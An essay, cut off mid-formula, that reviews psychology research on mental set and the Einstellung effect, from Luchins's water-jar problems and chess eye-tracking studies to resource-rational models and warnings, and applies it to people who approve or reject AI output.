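# Mental Set in Human Review of AI Output: The Einstellung Effect, Warnings and the Design of Oversight

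## Mental set, the water-jar experiment and the reviewer of AI work

Mental set is a person's readiness to handle a new problem in a practised way because that way worked before. Psychologists also call it by the German word Einstellung, and they speak of the Einstellung effect when it makes a person miss a better response. The classic demonstration comes from a long series of experiments with puzzles about jars of water, which the American psychologist Abraham Luchins published in 1942.

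A similar question arises about people who check the work of AI systems. Suppose a reviewer has approved forty sound outputs of the same kind in a row, and the forty-first has the same layout and tone but contains a fault. Do those approvals make the fault harder to catch, just as practice on one kind of jar problem makes a simple answer harder to see?

### What a reviewer does

Here, a reviewer is a person who accepts or rejects an AI system's output or proposed action before it takes effect. A programmer reads a code change that a model has written and either merges it into the shared code or sends it back. Someone running an AI agent (a system that carries out a task in many steps, using software tools) gets a prompt to allow or refuse an action, such as deleting a file or sending a message. A doctor sees a suggested diagnosis or dose and adopts or overrides it. A code change may run to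 hundreds of lines and come with tests, while a permission prompt may show a single command. But in each case the reviewer either accepts or rejects, and if the system is reasonably good, accepting is usually right.

A false acceptance occurs when a reviewer approves an output that they should have rejected. The catch rate is the share of faulty outputs that the reviewer rejects, and the base rate of faults is the share of reviewed outputs that are faulty. If a reviewer checks N outputs with a base rate b and a catch rate c, the expected number of false acceptances is N × b × (1 − c).

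Suppose 20 of 1,000 outputs are faulty, a base rate of 2%. A reviewer who rejects 15 of the 20 has a catch rate of 75%. A reviewer who approves everything unread has a catch rate of zero but is still correct on 98% of the outputs. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor measure of a reviewer when faults are rare.

A low base rate of faults also gives reviewers a lot of practice in approving outputs. If faults fall at random at 2%, a reviewer sees on average 49 sound outputs before the first faulty one, and more than half of all runs of 30 outputs contain no fault. Luchins's subjects formed their habit on far fewer problems.

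### From Berlin to New York

The idea behind the experiment is older than Luchins's monograph. Between 1925 and 1930, Zener and Duncker, at the Berlin Institute, had people solve a run of problems by one method and then gave them a test problem with an obvious and simple solution. Most people overlooked that solution and used the method they had been practising, while control groups tended to find it. Zener and Duncker did not publish this work, but *On Some Factors Influencing Mechanization in Problem Solving* (Shulman, 1951), a master's thesis at McGill University, outlines it.

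Luchins began studying the problem in New York under Max Wertheimer, a founder of Gestalt psychology, which treated perception and thinking as organised wholes. He submitted part of the work as a doctoral thesis at New York University. In *On Being Wertheimer's Student*, a talk from 1993, Luchins recalled that one examiner thought the critical ratios were impossibly large and suspected an uncontrolled variable. (A critical ratio is the difference between two groups divided by its standard error, so a large one means that chance is an unlikely explanation.) Luchins repeated the experiment in one of the examiner's own classes, and a show of hands indicated that most of the students had used the roundabout method. The examiner was amazed but still unconvinced.

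Wertheimer insisted that Luchins publish the thesis together with all the related experiments in one monograph, which took nearly three more years. Binz and Schulz (2022), in *Reconstructing the Einstellung Effect*, refer to the 1942 publication as the doctoral thesis, but by Luchins's account it was a larger work.

Luchins did not coin the term Einstellung, an everyday German word for an attitude or the setting of a device. Shulman notes that he took his definition from a 1934 work by Warren, as a set that "immediately predisposes an organism to one type of motor or conscious act". Luchins was interested in the point at which, in the monograph's words, "the habit masters the individual". He and Edith Luchins repeated the phrase in a 1950 paper. Psychology Software Tools, which makes software for running psychology experiments, reprints the paper's opening alongside its own version of the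 jar task.

### The jar problems

In each problem, the subject has unmarked jars of known capacity and as much water as needed, and must measure out a stated amount. In *Why Good Thoughts Block Better Ones*, Bilalić and McLeod (2014) work through a typical case, in which jars A, B and C hold 21, 127 and 3 units and the target is 100. The subject fills B, then pours from it into A until A is full, which leaves 106 units in B. Filling C from B twice removes 6 more and leaves 100. The formula is B − A − 2C.

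Several more problems follow with different numbers but the same formula. These are the set problems, and solving them all by one method builds the mental set. The next problem has jars of 23, 49 and 3 and a target of 20. The practised method still works (49 − 23 − 6 = 20), but it is simpler to fill A and pour off enough to fill C once (23 − 3 = 20). A critical problem is one that can be solved by both the practised method and a simpler one.

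With jars of 28, 76 and 3 and a target of 25, the practised method fails because it gives 76 − 28 − 6 = 42. Only the simple method works, 28 − 3 = 25. Luchins included this problem, called the extinction problem, to disrupt the habit. Two more critical problems follow it to test whether the habit comes back.

The complete list appears in *同一問題による同一大学・同一学部学生の15年間の変化* (2006), a Japanese study of how students in one university faculty changed over 15 years on this task.

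| Problem | A | B | C | Target | B − A − 2C gives | Simple method | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29 | 3 | none | 20 | not applicable | A − 3B | Example |
| 2 | 21 | 127 | 3 | 100 | 100 | none | Set |
| 3 | 14 | 163 | 25 | 99 | 99 | none | Set |
| 4 | 18 | 43 | 10 | 5 | 5 | none | Set |
| 5 | 9 | 42 | 6 | 21 | 21 | none | Set |
| 6 | 20 | 59 | 4 | 31 | 31 | none | Set |
| 7 | 23 | 49 | 3 | 20 | 20 | A − C | Critical |
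| 8 | 15 | 39 | 3 | 18 | 18 | A + C | Critical |
| 9 | 28 | 76 | 3 | 25 | 42 | A − C | Extinction |
| 10 | 18 | 48 | 4 | 22 | 22 | A + C | Critical |
| 11 | 14 | 36 | 8 | 6 | 6 | A − C | Critical |

The list also shows that there were five set problems. Other writers count five too, but Shulman counts six. Problem 1 is an example that shows the subject how the puzzles work. It has only two jars and its solution is A − 3B (29 − 9 = 20), so it cannot train anyone in B − A − 2C. Shulman puts the first critical problems at numbers seven and eight and the extinction problem at number nine, which fits the list only if his six include the example. DePaul University's *The water jar problem (Luchins, 1942)*, a teaching page, has the same first nine problems in the same order. The number six may come partly from a paper-and-pencil maze version that Luchins gave to schoolchildren, in which, by Shulman's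 description, the first six mazes all shared one long winding path.

A problem's appearance does not show which type it is. If the middle jar of problem 11 is changed from 36 to 39, the practised method gives 9 instead of the target of 6, and the critical problem becomes an extinction problem. *Mind the Trap*, a later study with the jar task, includes an extinction problem with those numbers. A subject who has stopped checking whether the formula fits will not notice the change. Faulty AI output can likewise differ from sound output by only a single digit.

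### Practised and unpractised subjects

Luchins tested thousands of people of many ages and levels of schooling. In one group of college freshmen, Shulman reports, 77% of the answers to the first two critical problems used the long method the students had practised. They then met an extinction problem, on which that method failed. On the next two critical problems, where it worked again, the share was lower but still in the sixties. The written warning "Don't be blind" also weakened the habit without removing it.

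The long method gives a correct answer on a critical problem but fails on the extinction problem, which many practised subjects declared insoluble. *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect*, by Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, reports that a control group given only the extinction problem solved it quickly, so the difficulty came from what the practised subjects had done beforehand. *When Familiar Solutions Block Better Ones*, an anonymous teaching page, gives failure rates of 64% for practised subjects and 5% for controls, though I would not rely on the exact percentages.

 

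Descriptions of the control group vary. Crooks and McNeil (2009), in *Increased Practice with "Set" Problems Hinders Performance on the Water Jar Task*, describe people who skipped the set problems and used the simple method on the later ones. Either arrangement tests whether the simple method is hard to find in the first place.

Luchins had claimed, without giving systematic evidence, that adding more set problems after the first made no difference. Crooks and McNeil also tested this claim themselves. They randomly assigned 81 undergraduates to solve 0, 1, 5, 10, 20 or 40 set problems, followed by Luchins's own critical and extinction problems, and asked them to work as fast as they could while staying accurate.

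| Set problems solved first | Used the simple method on both of the first two critical problems | Solved the extinction problem |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76% | 95% |
| 1 | 22% | 89% |
| 5 | 27% | 100% |
| 10 | 0% | 100% |
| 20 | 12% | 75% |
| 40 | 7% | 43% |

A single set problem was enough to produce most of the drop on the critical problems. Failures on the extinction problem appeared only after much more practice. Everyone who had solved five or ten set problems got it right, but fewer than half did after forty. Accounts of Luchins's work report high failure rates after only five set problems, which suggests that the size of the effect depends heavily on who the subjects are and how the experimenter runs the session. The practised groups averaged only twelve students, and the downward trend on the extinction problem only just reached statistical significance (p = .048). The result still matters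 for reviewers, who can approve far more than five routine items in a row.

In the Japanese study, science students solved zero, two or four set problems before two test problems. In 1988, 27 of 39 students with no set problems found the flexible solution to both test problems, compared with 21 of 49 after two set problems and 9 of 41 after four. In 2003, the counts were 13 of 30, 2 of 31 and 1 of 31. Practised students did worse than unpractised students in both years, but unpractised students also did worse in 2003 than in 1988. A result for practised people therefore means little without an unpractised group from the same place and time, and the same holds for a reviewer's catch rate after a long run of approvals.

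Time pressure makes the effect stronger. Shulman reports that Luchins's subjects stuck to the long method more when they were pressed for time, even though the short one would have been faster. Shulman also describes a 1950 experiment by Rokeach in which the groups with the least time to reflect before writing an answer were the most rigid. When Luchins and Luchins replaced the numbers on paper with real jars and fluid, the habit largely survived. They blamed attitudes to arithmetic and problem solving that their subjects brought with them.

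A reviewer who meets a faulty output is in something like the position of a subject at problem 9, because the response that has worked every time so far now gives a wrong result. But the subject has to find an answer, while the reviewer has to judge one already given. Subjects learn a formula from practice with the jars. It is less obvious what reviewers learn from repeatedly approving outputs, beyond expecting the next one to be sound. Extending Luchins's findings to reviewers of AI work therefore needs a separate argument.

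## How a familiar solution holds attention

Luchins's answer sheets show that people who have practised one method miss a simpler one, but not whether they never look for another method or look and fail to see it. The most developed explanation is about attention, and much of the evidence for it comes from recordings of chess players' eye movements.

In their 2010 review, Bilalić and colleagues describe what happens when a person recognises a problem as one of a familiar type. Recognition activates a schema, which is stored knowledge about how to deal with problems of that type, and the usual method comes to mind. The schema then directs attention towards the parts of the problem that matter for that method and away from the rest. The person therefore tends to notice what fits the method, which makes the method seem right, and doesn't examine features that suggest a different one. Throughout,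 the person believes they are considering the problem with an open mind.

### The smothered mate

Chess is useful for testing this account because ratings measure a player's skill precisely, on a scale with a mean of 1500 and a standard deviation of 200. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008), in *Inflexibility of Experts*, gave strong players a position in which White could force checkmate in two ways. One was the smothered mate, a five-move sequence that young players learn early. White gives up the queen to lure an enemy piece onto the king's escape square, and a knight then delivers mate. The other way was less familiar but took only three moves. The players had unlimited time to find the shortest win and thought aloud as they searched.

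This position was a critical problem in Luchins's sense, but the players needed no set problems first because they had known the smothered mate for years. Those who missed the shorter, three-move mate then saw an extinction problem, the same position with one black bishop moved so that the smothered mate no longer worked but the three-move mate still did. Three groups of weaker players tried only the extinction problem, and their results showed how hard the three-move mate was to find by itself.

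| Skill level | Standard deviations above average | Players | Found the shorter mate, smothered mate possible | Found the shorter mate, smothered mate ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grand Master | 5.5 | 6 | 100% | not needed |
| International Master | 5 | 6 | 50% | 100% |
| Master | 4 | 11 | 18% | 100% |
| Candidate Master | 3 | 11 | 0% | 100% |
| Class A | 2 | 8 | not compared | 63% |
| Class B | 1 | 8 | not compared | 13% |
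| Class C | 0 | 8 | not compared | 0% |

All the stronger players noticed the smothered mate first and then looked for a shorter solution. None of the Candidate Masters found one until the bishop had moved, and then all of them did.

Bilalić and colleagues estimated that the familiar solution lowered players' performance by about three standard deviations of skill. International Masters did roughly as well with the smothered mate on the board as Class A players did without it, and Masters did roughly as well as Class B players. The match between Candidate Masters and Class C players means little, since both scored zero. But a second experiment, with four other positions and new groups of experts, found a similar gap. With a familiar move available, International Masters and Grand Masters gave the best move in 92% of their answers, compared with 69% for Masters and 35% for Candidate Masters.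 Without the familiar move, Class A, B and C players scored 91%, 66% and 47%.

Lack of effort does not explain the failures. In the first experiment, players who missed the shorter mate searched for a median of 8 or 9 seconds after spotting the smothered mate, about as long as the 7 to 10 seconds that other players took to find the shorter one.

The researchers then recorded the eye movements of new groups of Candidate Masters. Bilalić and McLeod report that five players saw the critical problem. Some squares mattered only for the smothered mate and others only for the shorter one. The players said they were looking for a faster win, but their eyes stayed mostly on the smothered-mate squares. One player, told afterwards that there had been a shorter mate, protested, "I would have noticed such a simple solution."

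Another group saw only the extinction problem. These players at first divided their gaze about equally between squares that mattered for the solution and other squares, then concentrated on the important ones shortly before announcing the answer. They took 37 seconds on average. Bilalić and colleagues report that comparable players who had already struggled with the critical problem took 78 seconds, even though they had seen nearly the same position before.

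### Good moves and blunders

The smothered mate wins the game, so a player who settles for it only takes two moves longer to win. Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, tested what happens when the familiar move is bad. They recruited 17 experts and 17 novices; the novices were active club players without a rating. Each player saw twelve positions and had up to three minutes per position to choose White's best move. Eight of the positions were included to disguise the study's purpose.

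The other four positions each seemed to offer a familiar checkmate in one corner of the board, but Black's defenders prevented it, and the best move was elsewhere. In the first, the familiar move still improved White's game, though less than the best move did. In the other three, it was a blunder that lost material or badly weakened White's position.

When the familiar move was good but not best, 8 of the 17 experts (47%) and 8 of the 17 novices chose it. The other nine experts each found one of the best moves. When the familiar move was a blunder, none of the experts chose it and most novices avoided it.

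Both groups looked at the tempting corner almost immediately, the experts after 0.4 seconds on average and the novices after 0.7. In the first position, the nine successful experts then looked at it less and less, while the sixteen players who chose the familiar move showed no reliable decline. In the blunder positions, both experts and novices gradually looked away.

Bilalić and McLeod later wrote that players "detected the alternative" when the familiar sequence was obviously a mistake. The finding shows only that players avoided the mistake, which they could have done without finding the best move.

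Sheridan and Reingold suggest that a blunder gives the player feedback that the familiar method does not work, which is a reason to keep searching. A good move gives no such feedback. If the same is true of reviewers, a mental set should make them more likely to miss a better option than a gross error. A programmer might approve code that works but is needlessly complicated, and still notice code that plainly cannot run.

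But the evidence for this limit is thin, because it comes from comparing one position with three others, and that position always came first. The interviews afterwards also revealed a more worrying mistake. Of the sixteen players who chose the good familiar move, two experts and four novices had not ruled out checkmate, although no checkmate was possible. They had misjudged the part of the board that they kept looking at. The mistake did little harm only because the move happened to be decent.

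The second experiment by Bilalić and colleagues also includes a counterexample. In one of its four positions, the familiar move led to a forced loss, yet only 13% of the Candidate Masters, or one or two players out of twelve, found the best move. Half of the Class C players found it when the familiar move was unavailable. The scores do not show how many Candidate Masters chose the losing move. A losing move probably breaks the mental set only if the player can see that it loses.

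### Whether expertise protects

Only a player who has learned the smothered mate can fixate on it, and some older experiments also suggest that expertise can be a hazard. People who knew a lot about baseball did worse on word-association puzzles when their knowledge suggested wrong answers, and bridge experts had more trouble than novices adapting to deep changes in the rules. Bilalić and colleagues object that these experiments tested experts outside their own field, since bridge with new rules is a different game.

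Within chess, more skilled players were less prone to fixation. In the smothered-mate experiment, a rating 100 points lower cut the odds of finding the shorter mate by a factor of 3.67. In the second experiment, the factor was 1.82. Some players weaker than the Candidate Masters also saw the smothered-mate position, and all of them missed the shorter mate.

In the second experiment, the strongest players, International Masters and Grand Masters, saw the best move immediately in 50% of cases, compared with 25% for Masters and 9% for Candidate Masters. When they did not see it immediately, they were also more likely to find it later, doing so in 11 of 12 cases, compared with 13 of 24 for Masters and 11 of 32 for Candidate Masters. These later counts exclude one position in which nobody saw the best move immediately.

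A third experiment tested whether players could become fixed on rejecting a plan. All twelve players specialised in the same line of play. In the first position, a standard pawn advance was the right move. In the second, a bishop stood on a different square, and all twelve recognised that the advance was now wrong. In the third, the bishop was still on that square, but other changes had made the advance right again. Four of the five Grand Masters found it, and none of the seven other players did. Most of those seven thought of the advance and dismissed it. A reviewer who has learned to reject outputs with a certain feature could likewise reject a sound output that has it.

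Experts also underestimate the effect. Bilalić and colleagues showed both mates to twelve other experts and asked how many players would find the shorter one. The experts predicted that 74% of Masters and 59% of Candidate Masters would find it, but 18% of Masters and no Candidate Masters did.

The researchers conclude that more expertise helps people avoid inflexibility. Their data support this for chess, but the protection was strongest in players about five standard deviations above average. Candidate Masters are very good players, yet the familiar mate kept every one of them from finding the better solution. In Sheridan and Reingold's first position, experts were as likely as novices to choose the familiar move. Someone who is very good but not exceptional at checking AI work may also be susceptible.

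### How the bias grows with practice

Chess players arrive with habits already formed, so experiments like these cannot show a set forming, but practice within a session can change which solution a player sees. Bilalić and colleagues describe a 1990 experiment by Pertti Saariluoma in which players solved four smothered-mate problems and were then given a position with both a smothered mate and two shorter solutions. Ten of the twelve players missed both shorter solutions. After practising one of them, they used it when the position came up again but still overlooked the other.

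Ninomiya, Terai and Miwa (2022) followed the process with an eye-tracker in *Differences in the distribution of attention to trained procedure*. Sixty students at Nagoya University worked on a version of the jar task with five jars, A to E. They first learned the formula C − D − E, then had fifty critical problems that C − A also solved. The jars needed only for the long formula were on the right of the screen and the others on the left, so a student's gaze showed which jars they were examining. Of the 46 students in the main analysis, 31 found the short formula at some point.

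The gaze analysis compared 21 students who found the short formula with 15 who never did. The researchers detected no difference between the groups on the first set problem, although their test could rule out only a difference of about one standard deviation or more. There was a clear difference in the two problems before a student first reported the short formula, when those students were still answering with the long formula but already spent more time looking at the jars it did not use. The students who never found the short formula shifted their gaze further towards the jars in the long formula as the problems went on.

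This experiment is the closest match to a reviewer's situation, because the practised formula always gave correct answers, so students had no reason to change. But the researchers planned the analysis of growing bias only after seeing their other results. The unsuccessful students had no moment of discovery to compare, so the researchers estimated their later gaze from a straight line fitted to each student's data. The experiment also cannot show whether looking around led to the discovery or a first suspicion led students to look around.

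People do not always abandon a familiar method when it fails. Blech, Gaschler and Bilalić (2020), in *Why do people fail to see simple solutions?*, had people think aloud while they solved Luchins's jar problems. On the extinction problem, those who showed the Einstellung effect kept trying variations of the old method. Thinking aloud did not change the size of the effect.

### What eye movements leave open

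The attentional account rests partly on direct measurement. Players report which solution they noticed first and whether they are still searching, and an eye-tracker records where they look. Researchers infer the stored schema from this behaviour. The claim that gaze direction causes the failure is also an inference, because none of these experiments directed people's eyes to the neglected squares or jars to see whether they would then find the answer.

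Gaze is also an imperfect measure of thought, because a player looking at the same squares may be stuck or planning ahead. In Sheridan and Reingold's first position, the experts who found the best move returned to the tempting corner more often than the players who stayed fixed on it, though their visits were shorter. Some of these experts had been working out how the best move would affect the pieces there.

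In anagram puzzles, a familiar pattern can interfere without holding the solver's gaze. In *The Einstellung effect in anagram problem solving*, Ellis and Reingold (2014) gave 60 students 72 puzzles, each with three letters in the middle of the screen and three more around them. The students had to make a five-letter word from the middle letters and two of the others. If the answer was TOUCH, the middle letters might spell HOT or form a jumble such as THO.

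Correct answers took an average of 15.3 seconds when the middle letters formed a word and 13.4 seconds when they did not. The difference in accuracy was too small to be reliable. Each look at the word was shorter than a look at a jumble, and the students looked longer at the surrounding letters, contrary to the chess account, which predicts that the word would hold their gaze. Ellis and Reingold suggest that a word is easy to keep in mind but hard to break up, so the students had trouble fitting new letters into it. The familiar word may still have biased their search for an answer in ways the eye-tracker could not detect.

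*Overcoming cognitive set bias requires more than seeing an alternative strategy* presents a more direct challenge. It tested American adults on a task that could be solved by a slow, familiar strategy or by a shortcut, which became available when a triangle appeared on the screen. Although 89% of the participants kept to the familiar strategy, they often looked at the triangle first. Participants who then watched a video of the shortcut became 24 times as likely to use it as those who watched a video of the familiar strategy, but ten of them (29%) still almost never used it. Misdirected gaze therefore cannot be the whole explanation, since people can look at the relevant feature, learn what it is for and still use the familiar strategy.

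Whether the findings from puzzles apply to professional work is even less certain. Radiologists who find one abnormality on a scan sometimes miss others, and Bilalić and McLeod present this as a form of the Einstellung effect. But Sheridan and Reingold describe the causes of the error as controversial. One possibility they offer is that radiologists' attention is drawn to features like those of the first abnormality.

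## Whether sticking with a practised method is an error

On a critical problem, the practised method gives the right answer. A subject who uses it loses at most the time the simpler method would have saved, and psychologists disagree about whether using it is a mistake.

Luchins considered sticking with a practised method an error. He thought practice had put his subjects in a mechanised state of mind in which they "have lost the possibility of a free genuine view of the task". On another view, they were sensibly saving effort, because they had a method that worked, every problem so far had needed it, and searching for a better one would take time and might turn up nothing. The same dispute arises over a reviewer who approves AI output from habit. If the habit saves effort, reviewers will return to it whenever checking seems to take more effort than it is worth.

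### What a shortcut is worth

Shulman objected in 1951 that a person who has learned the long jar method can apply it to a critical problem in a few seconds, and would probably need longer to find the short one.

Later timings suggest that he underestimated how much time the long method takes. Crooks and McNeil found that students who had solved 40 set problems still took an average of 18 seconds to solve the last one. They give no times for the simple method, so how much time it would save is uncertain. Whether the long method counts as an error also depends on the instructions. Crooks and McNeil asked for speed and accuracy, and someone who uses the long method quickly can meet both demands. *Mind the Trap* told participants to apply the simplest and shortest solution, which makes the long method an error however fast it is.

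Shulman answered his own objection with a task in which the long method was plainly laborious. Twenty-two first-year students traced eleven paper mazes while seeing their hands only in a mirror. In the first six mazes, a long zigzag path led to the goal and a barrier closed the short, straight one. In the seventh and eighth, both paths were open. Tracing slanted lines in a mirror is hard, and the first maze took some students up to ten minutes. The short path took a single upward stroke and a few seconds. Shulman had asked for fast, smooth tracing and had mentioned that intelligence tests usually include this kind of task, so the students had good reason to want the short path.

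Twenty of the 22 took the long path on the seventh maze and 19 on the eighth. On the ninth, where a barrier closed the long path, 15 took it anyway, and most of them drew straight through the barrier without noticing it. In a comparison group of 22 who traced the mazes in direct view, 19, 12 and 7 students took the long path on the same three mazes. More students kept to the long path when it was harder to trace, which is the opposite of what we would expect if they simply wanted to save effort. Shulman attributed this to the students becoming absorbed in controlling their hands and losing sight of the goal. All those who had kept to the long path said afterwards that they had not seen the short one was open.

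Each group then traced the series again, with the mirror group now working in direct view and the other group in the mirror. Only one student in each group showed the habit. The rest, including those struggling with the mirror for the first time, expected a short path to open sooner or later and watched for it. Looking evidently took little effort once they had a reason to do it. In the first series, six short paths in a row had been closed, so not looking was partly a reasonable choice, though it turned out badly.

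Shulman also tried marking every closed path with a large red barrier. The missing barrier was easy to notice on the critical mazes, and in preliminary results far fewer students took the long path.

### Practice, hurry and stress

In Crooks and McNeil's experiment, more practice made students less flexible even after the extinction problem. Among students who had done no set problems, 95% used the simple method on both of the last two critical problems, compared with 73% of those who had done five and 29% of those who had done forty. Many in the last group had failed the extinction problem, so they had not learned from it that a simple method existed.

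Saving effort could explain part of this trend. The last set problem took an average of 32 seconds in the group that solved only one and 18 seconds in the group that solved forty. As students get faster with the old method, switching to a new one saves them less time. But saving effort does not explain why more than half of the forty-problem group failed the extinction problem, which the old method could not solve. Fatigue might explain those failures, since that group had worked for up to half an hour longer. Crooks and McNeil doubt it because the students were still getting faster, but they acknowledge that their design cannot separate fatigue from practice.

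Some theories predict that flexibility returns with enough practice, because a fully automatic method leaves attention free for reflection. Crooks and McNeil saw no sign of recovery within 40 problems, although they think it might take more than that. A reviewer who has approved thousands of outputs is far outside that range.

Practice can lead a learner to take a longer route even when it already knows a shorter one. Shulman let ten rats learn a short, direct path to food, then used a harness to force each of them along a zigzag path about fifty times. When he removed the harness, they took the zigzag path far more often than they had before the forced runs.

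Huang, Tang and Hu (2018), in *Unconditional Perseveration of the Short-Term Mental Set in Chunk Decomposition*, tested the effect of practice on a task in which people had to look for a second answer. Thirty-two students at Jiangxi Normal University removed part of a Chinese character so that another real character remained. They could remove either a radical, which can stand alone, or a single stroke, which has no meaning by itself. The practice characters had only radical solutions, while the test characters had both kinds, and students had two turns to answer. Students found fewer stroke solutions, and found them more slowly, after five to eight practice characters than after one.

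In a second experiment, with 28 students, the test characters looked different and had only a stroke solution. More practice made the students slower but not less accurate. A person who settles for the first adequate answer is plausibly saving effort, but these students had to keep looking, and practice still hindered them. In the first experiment, however, participants could end the search early by pressing a key.

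Shulman summarises several unpublished studies from 1950 in which stress, like time pressure, often strengthened the habit. Robert Harris put people under stress with a hostile experimenter, an unsolvable problem and a false report that they had neurotic tendencies. They took longer than unstressed people to solve the extinction problem, but used the long method no more often on the critical problem. Stress seems to have made the habit harder to drop but not easier to acquire. Emory Cowen found more rigidity after a threat to self-esteem than after mild frustration, and less when people who expected a threat received praise instead.

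The effect of stress varied with the situation. In Shulman's mazes, students who already expected a shortcut found it despite the frustration the mirror caused. Stress and hurry probably matter most when nothing prompts a person to look for one.

### The resource-rational model

The argument that sticking with a practised method saves effort now has a mathematical form. *Resource-rational analysis* (Lieder and Griffiths, 2020) sets out an approach that treats human thinking as the best use of limited computational resources. An apparent error may then be part of a strategy that is worthwhile overall. Binz and Schulz applied this idea to the Einstellung effect. They reconstructed the data from Luchins's experiments and fitted one model to all of them, including those in which he changed the number of problems, mixed different types, hurried his subjects or told them to pay more attention.

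Binz and Schulz's model combines three principles: people prefer solutions that take little physical effort, avoid demanding mental work, and learn which kinds of problem they tend to meet. A person starts with preferences among methods, formed by experience, and shifts them towards whatever brings more reward in the present case, as far as time allows. Binz and Schulz report that the model reproduces all the effects in Luchins's data only when it includes all three principles. They also question the usual assumption that the shortest solution is best, since finding it takes mental effort.

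Ortega and Stocker (2016), in *Human Decision-Making under Limited Time*, give a general formula for models of this family:

P(y | x) = P(y) × exp(β × U(x, y)) / Z(x)

Here x is the problem and y is a possible choice. P(y) is the prior, the probability of making that choice before considering the problem. U(x, y) is the value of the choice for this problem, and β measures how much the person can deliberate. Z(x) is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. When β is close to zero, the person chooses by habit. As β grows, the value of each choice matters more, and with unlimited deliberation the person always picks the best one.

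With only two methods, Z cancels out and the formula becomes a statement about odds. If the new method is better by an amount Δ, then

odds of old to new = prior odds × exp(−βΔ)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that practice has given the old method prior odds of 19 to 1, a probability of 95%. If βΔ = 1, the odds fall to 19 × 0.368, or about 7 to 1, and the person still chooses the old method about 87% of the time. If βΔ = 3, the odds fall to 19 × 0.050, or 0.95 to 1, and the person chooses it about 49% of the time. The table also includes a more practised person, with prior odds of 99 to 1.

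| βΔ | Chooses old method, prior odds 19 to 1 | Chooses old method, prior odds 99 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 99% |
| 1 | 87% | 97% |
| 2 | 72% | 93% |
| 3 | 49% | 83% |
| 4 | 26% | 64% |

Practice raises the prior odds of the old method, and time pressure lowers β. Both make people more likely to choose the old method, even though the new one is as good as before.

Ortega and Stocker tested the formula on 30 people who solved visual puzzles by choosing one of eight colour combinations. After training at 10 seconds per puzzle, people had 1.25, 2.5 or 5 seconds, without knowing which. The less time they had, the more they chose the combinations they generally favoured, above all the one that was most often correct. A version of the model without the prior fitted their choices less well, which is evidence that people under pressure fall back on habit rather than just answering at random.

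### What the model leaves open

The model's main achievement is explaining the effects of practice and hurry with the same few quantities. It is weaker as a defence of people who stick with the old method. Researchers generally estimate β from the choices they want to explain, so they assign a low β to anyone who ignores a large advantage. Calling the choice optimal then means that it is optimal for someone who could do only that much thinking. A stronger test would measure the effort of thinking separately and predict the choices from it.

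If people learned by counting each method's successes, starting from one imaginary success for each, their prior odds for the long method would be 2 to 1 after one set problem and 41 to 1 after forty. Crooks and McNeil's students changed much faster at the start. The share who used the simple method on both early critical problems fell from 76% to 22% after one set problem. The odds fell elevenfold, whereas counting would only have halved them. Perhaps the students reasonably inferred that an experimenter who sets one puzzle of a certain kind will set more. A faster learning rule could match the drop, but a rule chosen to do so would not explain why it happened.

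Choice probabilities also cannot distinguish a person who saw the shortcut and declined it from one who never saw it. Ortega and Stocker's formula describes people who act as if they were balancing value against effort, but it does not describe what they notice. The eye movements of chess players and the statements of Shulman's students suggest that many people do not see the alternative. Even so, a person can save effort without knowing it. Kool et al. (2010) found that people avoided mentally demanding options whether or not they were aware of the difference in demand, and that incentives changed how strongly they did so. Luchins may therefore have been right that his subjects were blind to the short method, while Binz and Schulz may be right that people usually lose less through such blindness than they would through constant searching.

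### When an economical habit fails

A habit that works well on average can still do badly in a recognisable type of case, such as an exception to the usual pattern. Lai and Gershman (2024), in *Human decision making balances reward maximization and policy compression*, tested a closely related model on 200 people, who learned by trial and error which of three keys to press for each of three images. In one task, the same key was best for two images and a different key was best for the third. When the researchers cut the response time from two seconds to one, people pressed the usual key more often for the third image, where it was second best, and they earned less overall. The share of second-best choices for the other two images did not reliably change.

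In another of their tasks, one image appeared three times as often as each other image. Among people whose choices depended little on which image they saw, those who leaned more towards the common image's key tended to gain more reward, compared with a condition in which all images were equally frequent. A bias towards the usual answer was therefore useful for people who had little attention to give the task.

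People who stick with a practised method can also lose help that a problem already gives them. *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise* discusses a finding by Weber and colleagues that many participants given problems in natural frequencies (counts of people rather than percentages) converted the counts back into probabilities, the more familiar form. Counts make such problems easier, so these participants lost that benefit.

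Whether a habit is efficient depends on how much is lost when it fails, and experience can be a poor guide to that. Suppose that examining an AI output takes a reviewer one minute and reveals any fault, that 2% of outputs are faulty, and that an undetected fault usually takes ten minutes to repair. Examining 200 outputs takes 200 minutes and prevents about 40 minutes of repairs, so habitual approval is the better policy. Now suppose that one fault in ten destroys data and loses 100 hours. The average loss per fault rises to about ten hours, and the same 200 minutes of checking prevents about 40 hours of losses.

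But the serious fault occurs in only one output in 500. About two-thirds of reviewers would get through 200 outputs without meeting it, so approving from habit would still look like the better policy to them. The prior in the model has the same weakness, because it reflects how often a choice was right and not how much is at stake when it is wrong. The stakes enter only through Δ, and only if the person recognises that this case is different. Sheridan and Reingold's chess experts all avoided the familiar move when it was a blunder, but they could see the danger on the board. A reviewer who can find the danger only by examining the output has no such signal when deciding whether to examine it.

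## What the warning "Don't be blind" did, and later tests of warnings

A warning can supply a signal that the problem itself lacks. Luchins tried this in his original experiments with 483 schoolchildren aged nine to twelve. Some of them had to write "Don't be blind" on their papers after the sixth problem, which was the last set problem, so they wrote the warning just before the first critical problem. Other classes did the same problems without the warning.

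Luchins meant "Don't be blind" as a reminder to pay attention. It did not mention a shorter method or where to look for one, so it was a general warning, which states that people are prone to an error but not where the error will occur. Many pupils did not take it as a warning, and some thought it was just more words to remember. Girls misread it more often than boys did, which may explain why the warned boys used the simple method more often than the warned girls.

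### How large the effect was

Later accounts describe the result in two ways. Some say that more than half of the warned subjects used the simplest method on the remaining problems, a claim that goes back to a 1959 book by Luchins and Edith Luchins. *Enhancing creativity by demonstrating individual vulnerability to fixation* (Neroni and Crilly, 2020) says in its review of earlier work that the instruction reduced the Einstellung effect by about 55 percent.

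These figures measure different things. "More than half" describes only the people who received the warning. A reduction of 55 percent compares them with people who did not. If u is the share of long solutions without the warning and w is the share with it, then

reduction = 1 − w/u

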